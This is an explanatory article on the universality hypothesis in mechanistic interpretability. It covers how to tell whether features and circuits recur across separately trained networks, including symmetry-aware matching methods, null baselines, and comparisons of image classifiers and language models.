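# Features and circuits that recur across trained neural networks

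## What does it mean for a structure to recur across networks?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the components of trained neural networks compute their outputs. Most findings come from a single network. A researcher notices a part that does a recognisable job, such as responding to curves in photographs, and works out how it does so. Quite often, a second network, trained separately, has a part that looks the same. The universality hypothesis is the claim that this normally happens. Whether it is true depends a good deal on what "the same" means.

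### One small network, trained twice

A neural network is a function made of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to the sum. Its output, σ(w·x + b), where w is the list of weights, is called its activation. A common choice of σ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Once the network is trained, its weights are fixed and only its activations vary with the input.

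XOR is a standard toy task in which a network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network has a couple of "hidden" neurons between its inputs and its output, and its weights start out random. A training algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights a little at a time to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. This process, from starting weights to final state, is a training run. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The network has converged once the loss has largely stopped falling, even if it still gets the task wrong. *investigating basin volume with xor networks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a tiny XOR network that got stuck at 75% accuracy, or three answers out of four, and became much easier to train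 with a third hidden neuron.

Now train the two-neuron version twice, from two seeds, and suppose both runs succeed and end with these (conveniently round) weights:

| | First hidden neuron | Second hidden neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | first − 2 × second |
| Run 2 | ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(b − a) | first + second |

Both networks give the right answer on all four inputs. Run 1 counts the ones and subtracts two if it finds both. Run 2 has one neuron for "a without b" and another for "b without a", and adds them. No neuron in either network has a counterpart in the other, and nobody could tell this from the answers. (Had run 2 ended with run 1's neurons in the opposite order, the list of weights would also look different, but nothing of interest would have changed.)

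In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted 56 ways to write even a function as simple as XOR using AND, OR and negation in formulas up to three levels deep.

### The parts that may recur

A layer of 100 neurons produces 100 activations for each input, which are the coordinates of a point in a 100-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in that space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. A single neuron is the simplest such direction. A circuit is a set of features or components, plus the weights between them, that carries out a computation. The two neurons in Run 2 and their output weights form a very small circuit.

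Definitions of "feature" vary. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, reserve the word for units that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require that a feature be causally relevant to the network's behaviour. Under that stricter definition, a direction that activates on the relevant inputs is only a candidate feature until it is shown to affect behaviour.

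Many neurons respond to more than one feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. In the same classifier, Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in one layer whose signal the next layer spread over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear together. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can respond to several features even when the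 network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. If the hypothesis is right, two networks could represent the same features using different combinations of neurons, and a neuron-by-neuron comparison would miss them.

Language models have two further parts that matter here. Nearly all of them are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each position. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it:

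new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") is a block of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. The attention output comes from several attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions available to it and adds in a weighted mixture of the information there. For instance, a head that puts nearly all its weight on the preceding token copies information one step forward.

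To separate features that share neurons, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the first. Given a vector of activations h, it computes

z = ReLU(Eh + b) (the encoder)

ĥ = Dz (the decoder)

where the matrices E and D and the vector b are learned. The list z is typically several times longer than h, but almost all its entries are zero for any one input. The decoder rebuilds h as a weighted sum of a few columns of D, and each column is a direction that a researcher can then inspect as a possible feature. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises large or numerous entries in z, and λ sets the balance. An SAE is itself the product of a training run and, as Barez and colleagues note, sensitive to how that run starts. So when the dictionaries of two networks disagree, the fault may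 lie with the SAEs.

### The universality hypothesis

The question is older than the name. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Their accuracies came out between 58.65% and 58.84%. Scores that close are compatible with two quite different situations. The networks might have learned radically different features that happen to work equally well, or they might have learned largely the same ones. Li and colleagues called the second possibility convergent learning, and defined it broadly enough to cover both individual features that match and groups of features that span similar low-dimensional spaces. (They found some of each, along with features peculiar to one network.)

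Five years later Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, put the idea in the form that most later work cites: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." This was the third of three claims they labelled speculative, after the claims that features are the basic units of networks and that weights connect them into circuits. They had in mind the biologist Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong, and they called their own evidence for universality anecdotal. They said that better evidence would require characterising several features carefully, showing that the same features form in many models, and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. Correlation alone would not be enough, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies fire on many of the same photographs but are different features.

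Recurrence matters because researchers can only take apart particular networks, but they nearly always want to draw conclusions about networks in general. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats this as a sampling problem. Psychologists test some people to learn about people in general, and they have at least some idea of what a representative sample would be, but nobody has such an idea for language models.

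Olah and colleagues compared the study of neural networks to anatomy, asking whether anyone would seriously study more than humans and a few domestic animals if every species had a completely unrelated anatomy. If universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and consult it for each new model. If it mostly fails, they would have to concentrate on a few models of particular social importance and start again whenever those models change. How far universality holds also affects how much researchers can learn about large networks from small ones, where much of the detailed work is done.

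*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a more practical worry with the example of a model trained on data about a disease. A circuit in that model might look like an account of how the disease works. If retraining from another seed produces a different circuit but equally good predictions, the first circuit may reflect the seed more than the disease.

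### Four levels of sameness

The two XOR networks are alike in one respect and different in another, so a yes or no can't adequately describe their similarity. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels at which networks can be alike to varying degrees, based on the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis. Networks are alike in function if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and in algorithm if they compute their outputs by the same steps. They are alike in representation if their activations contain the same information, such as a token's position in the text. They are alike in implementation if individual components, such as neurons or heads, do the same specialised job in each network.

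Runs 1 and 2 compute the same function with different algorithms. Networks can also differ one level further down, using the same algorithm on different internal encodings. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found this across seeds in *A Toy Model of Universality*, where they trained small networks to combine the elements of mathematical groups.

Two networks can easily represent the same information but implement it differently. Suppose one network stores a quantity x on its first axis and y on its second, while another stores x − y on the first and x + y on the second. Apart from scale, the second arrangement is the first rotated by 45 degrees. A later layer can recover x and y from either, yet no axis in one matches an axis in the other. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that language models trained from different seeds are related in roughly this way, with feature directions that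 match only after the right rotation is applied.

A mismatch between two networks' axes means little in the residual stream. No operation there singles out particular axes, so rotating the stream doesn't change the network's output if the weights that read from and write to it are rotated to match. The mismatch matters more inside an MLP layer, where the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and so gives individual neurons a significance that arbitrary directions lack.

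The algorithm is the hardest of the four levels to identify, because researchers have to decide what counts as the algorithm. Two network designs that add numbers on a clock face were once the standard example of one function computed by two algorithms, known as "Clock" and "Pizza". Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that both use the same algorithm. The algorithm can be unclear even within a single network. In one small network trained on XOR, Méloux and colleagues found 85 sub-networks that each computed the function perfectly on their own, with an average of 535.8 consistent logic-gate interpretations per sub-network. If the usual tests cannot settle which algorithm one tiny network runs, a claim that two networks run the same one needs a further standard.

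### Strong and weak universality

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong and weak versions of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, the same specific features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, networks share underlying principles, but each implements them in features and circuits that are partly arbitrary. A researcher could therefore carry over a finished description from one network to the next if strong universality held, but only an idea of what to look for if the weak version did.

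Barez and colleagues distinguish weak from strong universality slightly differently. They count convergence on algorithms and recurring computational patterns as weak universality, but require the internal representations themselves to approach a shared canonical form for strong universality. Two networks whose features match only after a rotation could show either kind, depending on whether a feature's direction is part of what defines it.

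Chughtai and colleagues took their results as evidence for the weak form and against the strong one. The reviews by Bereska and Gavves (2024) and Barez and colleagues (2026) also find the weak form better supported. Bali and colleagues consider the question unresolved because, they say, nobody had systematically measured how similar the components are.

Weak universality is easier to satisfy, since any two networks share some principle if one describes them vaguely enough. The claim is definite only where one can list the options in advance. For the group tasks, mathematics provides such a list, and one can check whether every network uses options from it, but no comparable list exists for a language model.

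### What may vary between networks

A finding of recurrence also depends on what the researcher changed from one network to the next. The main possibilities are:

- Seed. Gurnee and colleagues treat a new seed as the smallest change, so that the similarity between seeds gives a rough ceiling for what to expect from larger ones.
- Data order: the same examples in a different sequence. The seed often fixes this as well, in which case the two vary together.
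- Dataset: different examples, or a different mix, such as photographs of places instead of objects.
- Width, the number of neurons in a layer. If superposition is real, a wider network has less need to pack features together.
- Architecture: the number of layers, the kind of layer, and how they connect. Here one network may have no layer that corresponds to a given layer of the other.
- Optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes of weight. Bali and colleagues found that this choice can affect how well attention heads match across seeds even where it makes no appreciable difference to performance.

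A feature recurs in the weakest sense if it reappears when the same network is retrained with a different random seed, and in a much stronger sense if it appears in networks with different architectures and training data.

### Recurrence, persistence and importance

Recurrence across training runs is one of three things that a stable organisation involves. The structure must also persist within a run, meaning that it survives further training or alteration of the same network, and it must matter to what the network does. Recurrence alone establishes neither of these, so it isn't enough to show that such networks are organised that way.

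The XOR networks can show how a feature might recur in a network without affecting its output. If run 2 had a third hidden neuron, ReLU(a + b − 1), with an outgoing weight of zero, its activations would perfectly match those of the second neuron in run 1. That neuron makes run 1's output correct when both inputs are 1, but deleting its match from run 2 would change nothing. Only an intervention, such as switching the neuron off and checking the output, can distinguish the two cases.

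In real language models, a structure can also matter without recurring. Bali and colleagues found that in deeper layers, the attention heads that match worst across retrained networks tend to influence the output more than other heads in the same layer. A catalogue of recurring heads would therefore leave out some of the most influential ones.

Comparing any number of converged networks can't show whether a structure would persist under more training. That requires following a single network over time. Trott comes close to this by tracking heads that attend to the preceding token across 16 training checkpoints in Pythia, a family of open language models, using four model sizes and nine seeds per size. These heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in every network. But his curves show only the strongest such head in each network at each checkpoint, so one head could replace another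 without visibly changing the curve.

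## How can two networks be shown to contain the same structure?

Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, and which set a training run ends with is partly an accident. Subtracting one network's weights from another's therefore doesn't show whether the two contain the same structure. A useful comparison has to ignore differences between equivalent sets of weights without also ignoring real differences.

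### Reordering neurons

The XOR network with hidden neurons ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a + b − 1) has hidden constants (0, −1) and output weights (1, −2). Swapping the two neurons turns these into (−1, 0) and (−2, 1), which changes half of the network's eight numbers but none of its outputs. Averaging the two versions weight by weight produces two copies of ReLU(a + b − 0.5), each with an output weight of −0.5. That network outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, −0.5 when one of them is 1, and −1.5 when both are 1, whereas XOR gives 0, 1 and 0.

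Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, give the general rule for an MLP layer, W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where φ is the nonlinear function. Let P be a matrix that reorders the neurons. Then the weights

W₁′ = PW₁, b₁′ = Pb₁, W₂′ = W₂Pᵀ

compute the same function, because φ acts on each neuron separately and Pᵀ undoes the reordering. A layer of h neurons has h! orderings. For the 96 filters in the first layer of the image classifier that Li and colleagues trained, that comes to about 10¹⁵⁰.

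Replacing one ReLU neuron with two scaled-down copies also leaves the output unchanged, since ReLU(z) = ReLU(0.3z) + ReLU(0.7z). So one network may have two neurons where another has one, and a strict one-to-one pairing will show a difference that has no effect on the function.

### Rotating the residual stream

The algebra behind the residual stream's freedom to rotate is short. Let x be the stream at some position, and suppose a block adds W_out σ(W_in x) to it. Pick any rotation Q, so that QᵀQ = I, and replace x with Qx, W_in with W_inQᵀ, and W_out with QW_out. The block now reads

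W_inQᵀQx = W_in x

so the neurons inside it have exactly the activations they had before. What it adds is QW_out σ(W_in x), and the new stream is Q(x + W_out σ(W_in x)), which is the old stream rotated. The same substitution works in every block, and the last layer can undo Q.

Transformers normalise the stream before each block reads it, which complicates the argument. The common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root mean square, which rotation doesn't change, but then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned "gain". These gains are tied to particular axes, but folding them into the next weight matrix restores the freedom to rotate. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so LayerNorm must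 also be rewritten before the argument holds.

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that if the gains stay where they are, coordinates can only trade places and, under RMSNorm, change sign. Coordinate 17 of one model may then be minus coordinate 203 of another, and a procedure that looks for high positive correlations will avoid that match. When Sweeney scrambled the coordinates of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters in a known way, ordinary matching recovered just under half of the pairs, while matching on the absolute value of the correlation recovered all of them.

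By this reasoning the axes of a residual stream should be arbitrary, because the architecture treats all directions alike. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) start from the finding that they are not. They provisionally attribute this to Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation with the result that small language models developed no special axes when trained with plain gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam.

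| Part of a transformer | What can change without changing the output | Do individual axes have a special role? |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | Their order (with ReLU, also splitting a neuron in two) | Yes |
| Attention heads in a layer | Their order | Yes, in that each head is a unit |
| Queries and keys inside a head | Any invertible map of the queries, if the keys undo it | No |
| Residual stream | Any rotation, after folding in the gains | Not by design, though Adam gives some axes one |

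Queries and keys are the vectors whose dot product determines how much one position attends to another. Only this product affects the output, so the vectors can vary widely.

### Pairing up the parts

For neurons, the usual starting point is to run both networks on the same inputs and correlate their activations. If neuron i of network A has activation aᵢ and neuron j of network B has activation bⱼ, then

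rᵢⱼ = average of (aᵢ − mean of aᵢ)(bⱼ − mean of bⱼ), divided by the two standard deviations

Correlation divides by the standard deviations, so a neuron correlates perfectly with a scaled-up copy of itself. To check whether correlation was too crude, Li and colleagues repeated their matching with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear dependence. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

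The next step is to turn a table of correlations into pairs. Here is an invented one for two networks with three neurons each:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

A best-match rule pairs each neuron in A with the neuron in B that gives the highest entry. A1 and A2 are both paired with B1, A3 is paired with B2, and the average is 0.90. One-to-one assignment uses each neuron only once and chooses the pairing π that maximises the sum of rᵢ,π₍ᵢ₎, which the Hungarian algorithm finds without trying every ordering. Here that pairing is A1–B1, A2–B3 and A3–B2, with an average of 0.65. The entry for A2's match is only 0.15, even though B contains a very similar neuron, B1.

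Li and colleagues suggest that this happens in real networks. If one network covers a range of face features with six filters and another covers the same range with five, the sixth filter has to pair with something almost unrelated. Best match avoids this problem but can make the networks look more similar than they are. In the table, it gives every neuron of A a good partner, but B3 has no good partner in A, which only shows up when the match is also run from B to A.

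Researchers usually compare SAE features by direction instead. The cosine of two directions u and v is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs from different seeds on the residual stream of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if some direction there had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. Switching to Hungarian matching barely changed which features matched (the two sets overlapped by 0.978 out of 1). *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) also reports essentially the same share of matched features under both rules.

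Those SAEs all describe one network, so their directions use the same coordinates. For two separately trained networks, the cosine similarity between their directions means little until someone aligns the coordinates.

Another weakness of this rule is that it is commonly applied only to decoder directions, although each SAE feature also has an encoder direction. The encoder determines when the feature is active, so two features could write the same direction while responding to different inputs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore adds a stricter count, which includes a feature only if its encoder and decoder cosines both exceed 0.7 and both match it to the same partner. *PhysSAE* (2026) supplements the cosine with the correlation between the two features' activations.

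### Comparing subspaces and finding rotations

Two networks might use the same plane but different axes within it. Their subspaces can be compared using the overlap ‖UᵀV‖² / k, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning each network's k-dimensional subspace, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The overlap is 1 when the subspaces coincide, whatever axes each network uses, and averages k/d for random subspaces of a d-dimensional space.

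Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial case with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the other 80 almost every time. Each of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, yet the planes they found matched better than chance would explain. In GPT-2, too, the main directions of one SAE's unreliable features explained another's well. This second result is harder to judge because the unreliable features had an effective dimension of around 60% of the whole space, and two random subspaces of that size already overlap by 60%.

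If the whole space may have rotated, one can solve for the rotation. Let X hold network A's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each coordinate, and let Y hold network B's activations on the same inputs. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is

minimise ‖XR − Y‖² over all R with RᵀR = I

Expanding the square gives ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first two terms don't depend on R, so the best R is the one that makes the trace largest. If XᵀY has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ (U and V orthogonal, Σ diagonal and non-negative), then R = UVᵀ maximizes the trace. This R may include a reflection as well as a rotation.

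Theus and colleagues solve the same problem with weights in place of activations, to get one rotation for an entire residual stream. They then match heads by comparing two matrix products in the rotated coordinates, one governing where the head attends and one governing what it copies. (A fitted rotation can also carry an SAE dictionary from one network to another.)

Such fits need to be tested on inputs that weren't used for fitting. With a single input, some rotation maps any vector exactly onto any other of the same length, so a perfect score would not show that the networks share structure.

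| Rule | Differences it ignores | Differences it counts |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one assignment by correlation | Order and scale of neurons | A feature duplicated, or spread over several neurons |
| Best match by cosine | Order, length and duplicates | Any change of axes |
| Subspace overlap | Choice of directions within the subspace | A tilt of the subspace itself |
| Procrustes | Rotation or reflection of the whole space | Stretching some directions more than others |

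Measures that score whole representations at once, such as CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap, ignore rotations too.

### What chance alone would give

Every score needs a null baseline, the score that unrelated networks would get under the same rule. For directions, this baseline can be calculated from random unit vectors. In 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2, the cosine of two random unit vectors averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√768 ≈ 0.036. But a matching rule picks the best of many candidates, and Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries have 16,384 features each. A normally distributed number is at least 3.84 standard deviations above its mean about once in 16,384 draws, so the best random match should have a cosine of about 3.84 × 0.036 ≈ 0.14.

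A cosine threshold of 0.7 is more than 19 standard deviations above the mean for random pairs. The probability that a given random pair reaches it is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so chance similarity between random directions can't explain the matches. But the threshold is a fairly lenient test of whether two features are the same, because directions with a cosine of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart. A direction for x and a direction for an equal mixture of x and y would count as the same feature, since they are 45 degrees apart.

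Real dictionary directions are not spread evenly over the space. If the 16,384 candidates all lay within the same 50 dimensions, the best random match would be about 0.5. Gerasimov and colleagues used a better control, repeating the whole procedure on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. The share of features that reappeared in nearly every run fell sharply across a wide range of thresholds. Automatically written explanations of the untrained model's features could still score well, so a plausible label is no substitute for this test. When they raised the threshold for several types of SAE, the share of reliable features fell for every type, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. Such rankings are therefore safer to quote than any single percentage.

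Attention patterns have a much higher similarity floor. Bali and colleagues compared heads by the cosine between their attention matrices, which list how much each position in a prompt attends to itself and to every other position. This requires no alignment, because the positions are the same in every network. The floor is high because attention weights are never negative, each row sums to 1, and in a causal model (where positions can't attend to later ones) about half the matrix is zero for every head. In such a model, the first position can attend only to itself, so all heads have the same first row.

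Attention heads that do quite different jobs can still have attention patterns with a high cosine similarity, especially on short prompts. If one head spreads its attention evenly over all available positions and another attends only to the preceding token, their cosine similarity over a prompt of n tokens is √(Hₙ/n), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. That is 0.68 for 5 tokens, 0.54 for 10 and 0.30 for 50. Choosing the best match from 8 or 16 heads raises the baseline for unrelated heads further.

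Bali and colleagues found that their scores dropped sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. At least some of the drop is probably due to this floor falling. They also compared different heads within the same layer of one network and found them most similar in the early and late layers, where heads also matched best across seeds. Heads in those layers may match well across seeds partly because almost any pair of them would match well.

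### Why a high correlation is not enough

Two detectors can correlate far more strongly than chance would predict and still represent different features, like the fur and dog-body detectors that Olah and colleagues warned about. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 photographs show dogs, 950 of them furry, and that another 100 show fur without a dog. A perfect dog detector and a perfect fur detector would have a correlation of 0.92 on these photographs. On photographs of cats, rugs and hairless dogs, they would no longer respond together.

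Researchers can choose between two descriptions of a neuron by testing it on inputs for which the descriptions imply different responses. They can make these inputs if the dataset has too few. To test curve detectors in an image classifier, Olah and colleagues drew synthetic curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. The neurons responded only to curves near their expected orientation, and they did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.

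The weights can also provide evidence that two networks contain the same structure. Each curve detector had positive weights from earlier detectors of similar orientation, arranged along the shape of a curve, and negative weights from detectors of opposing orientation. Olah and colleagues set weights by hand according to this description and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. If two networks build their detectors from the same earlier features in the same arrangement, the similarity in the detectors' activity is unlikely to be a coincidence. A fur detector, for example, would need different earlier features from a dog detector, even if both responded to the same images.

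Ablation (switching a part off) shows whether the matched parts affect a network's output. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from an SAE's reconstruction of GPT-2's activations and fed the result back into the model. Removing features that reappeared in nearly every run hurt next-token prediction far more than removing four times as many features that almost never reappeared. So their lenient matching rule still picks out features that matter for prediction.

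An intervention can also test a particular match. Sweeney tried to pair residual-stream coordinates between separately trained language models, including Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. Pairing all the coordinates failed on held-out inputs, but between 0.5% and 3.1% of them stayed matched across different sets of prompts. Interventions on these coordinates transferred between models only when Sweeney kept the minus signs in the matches. This is better evidence than the correlations that suggested the pairs, though it covers a very small part of the network.

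### Naming what may differ

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about representations is incomplete until it specifies which transformations count as mere changes of description. They consider three sets, each containing the one before:

- Isometries: rotations, reflections and shifts. These preserve lengths and distances, including the Procrustes distance.
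- Similarities, which add uniform rescaling. Cosines and the angles between subspaces survive, but absolute lengths do not.
- Affine maps, which add any invertible stretching. A subspace keeps its dimension and two subspaces keep the dimension of their intersection, but angles mean nothing.

The more transformations a comparison allows, the more easily two networks count as the same. If it allows too many, a match is no longer evidence of shared structure. Yao and colleagues, citing earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues, point out that if a layer has at least as many coordinates as there are test inputs, some linear map will usually fit one network's activations to another's exactly.

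A comparison can also be too strict. According to Yao and colleagues, it must allow for every change that the architecture permits without affecting the output. Comparing cosines between the key vectors of an attention head fails this requirement. Changing the keys and adjusting the queries to compensate can alter the cosines without affecting the output, so they reflect one choice of weights rather than the function the model computes.

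One objection is that training produces a particular set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this, but say that anyone who wants to generalise must show that the geometry is stable across seeds and training runs. This seems right, and it leaves room for regularities that the architecture doesn't require. For example, training with Adam produces special axes, even though a rotation could remove them without changing any output.

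They also want anyone comparing models to name the input distribution, because two representations can have the same structure on one set of inputs and differ on another. For example, the fur and dog detectors behave almost identically on the 10,000 photographs above, but they would differ in a pet shop, where other animals also have fur.

### Testing for a shared interpretation

These methods all compare parts or activations, but researchers often want to know whether two networks solve a task in the same way. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test this "interpretive equivalence" without first working out either network's algorithm. Méloux and colleagues had shown that one circuit can fit many algorithms and one algorithm can fit many circuits, so Sun and Toneva compare whole families of implementations. They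 define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Their procedure, called Congruity, takes networks A and B and a task:

1. Alter components of A that lie outside its circuit for the task, which gives variants of A that should still run the same algorithm. Do the same for B.
2. Check whether one variant of A has activations closer to those of another variant of A or to those of a variant of B. Closeness here means how well a linear map can predict one set of activations from the other.
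3. Score 1 if A's own variant is at least as close, and 0 otherwise. Repeat with A and B exchanged, and add the two scores.
4. Average this sum over many rounds to get s, and report 1 − |s − 1|.

If the algorithms differ, each network's own variants should always be closer, so s is 2 and the result is 0. If the algorithms are the same, each comparison has roughly even odds of going either way, so s and the result are both about 1.

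Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they already knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand as transformers, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

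They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task, and that each family's circuit is consistent across model sizes. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

The language-model result agrees with the earlier circuit studies but doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. Models within a family also share training data and many design choices, any of which could make their activations easier to map onto each other. Two of the cross-family pairs scored higher than expected, for reasons Sun and Toneva could not identify. The method doesn't require a description of the algorithm, but someone must first find the circuit to know which components are safe to alter.

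## Which features recur in image networks?

Researchers have compared image classifiers part by part for longer than any other kind of network. Most of these classifiers are convolutional, meaning each neuron applies one small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. A neuron (also called a channel) therefore produces a map of activations, one for each position.

### Edge filters in the first layer

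The first layer works directly on pixels, so its filters can be displayed as small pictures. After training on photographs, many of them turn out to be Gabor filters, which are patches of parallel light and dark stripes that fade towards the rim. The weight at the point (x, y) is roughly

g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2s²) · cos(2πfu + φ), with u = x cos θ + y sin θ

Here θ sets the direction of the stripes, f how closely spaced they are, s the size of the patch and φ where the stripes fall within it. The output is large wherever the image has an edge or texture with the same orientation and fineness. Many of the other filters are blobs of colour. Olah and colleagues call it "a widely accepted fact" that first layers trained on natural images learn Gabor filters.

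The same type of filter recurs across networks, but its details can differ. In the four classifiers that Li and colleagues trained, the edge filter with the highest average activation was horizontal in two networks and vertical in the other two. Theorists have proposed reasons why wave-like filters should arise so often. It is less obvious that features should also recur in later layers, whose inputs are other neurons instead of pixels.

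### Four copies of one classifier

Li and colleagues used a lightly modified AlexNet, a 2012 design with five convolutional layers, and trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then matched the networks' neurons layer by layer, using ImageNet's validation images. Under the best-match rule, the share of neurons in the first network without a good counterpart in the second was:

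| Convolutional layer | Neurons | No match with a correlation above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

In the first layer, the best-match correlations ranged from almost 1 down to about 0.3. The best pairs in each of the first three layers were almost perfectly correlated, so some individual neurons do recur. In the fourth layer, only about 30 of the 384 neurons had a match at the threshold correlation of 0.5. That threshold is lenient, since a neuron with a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of its partner's variance.

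Some of the neurons without a single counterpart had several partial ones. To find these, Li and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicted each neuron in one network from the neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the map's weights to zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons predicted each target almost as well as the whole layer did (an error of 0.392 against 0.372). In the first layer, the average was 4.7 neurons, and the error rose more, from 0.170 with the whole layer to 0.235.

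A separate clustering analysis found such groups. In one group, four second-layer neurons from one network and three from another all responded to green objects.

The linear map predicted poorly for the third to fifth layers, even without a penalty. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the features there were specific to each network or whether they had fitted the map badly. Their results therefore show a good deal of recurrence in the first two layers but don't settle how much there is in the later ones.

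Features matched by correlation can still differ in strength between networks, because correlation doesn't measure how large the activations are. The most active second-layer neuron for horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8 in one network, while similar neurons in two others averaged about 27.

### Two less favourable comparisons

Li and colleagues had found matching groups with rather improvised methods, so Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) set out to define such groups exactly in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*. They treated a neuron's activations over all test inputs as a vector z. A group of neurons in network A matches a group in network B, within a tolerance ε, if every vector z in each group lies within ε‖z‖ of some weighted sum of the other group's vectors. Their algorithm starts with all the neurons in both layers and deletes any that fail this test. It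 repeats the test on the remaining neurons until all of them pass, and the similarity score is the fraction of neurons left.

Wang and colleagues trained five networks from different seeds for each of several designs, using VGG and ResNet, two families of deeper classifiers. The matching score was very low for most convolutional layers and almost zero in the deep networks. Layers near the input scored higher, as did some near the output, but Wang and colleagues explained this without relying on shared features in the layers between. Two accurate networks must agree at the output, and first-layer filters have so few weights that their activations span a small space. Even in the higher-scoring layers, they found very few small groups that matched.

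Wang and colleagues asked whether the networks had learned different things or whether subspace matching was a poor measure. The measure's strictness probably explains a good part of the result. Suppose the neurons of network B can predict 90% of the squared length of a neuron's activation vector from network A. The remaining distance is √0.1 ≈ 0.32 of the vector's length, so the neuron fails at a tolerance of 0.3. Li and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 amounts to a much looser tolerance of √(1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.87, once the means are subtracted. Deletions also compound, because removing a neuron from one network leaves the other network's neurons with fewer neurons to match against. Two layers could therefore share most of their information and still score close to zero.

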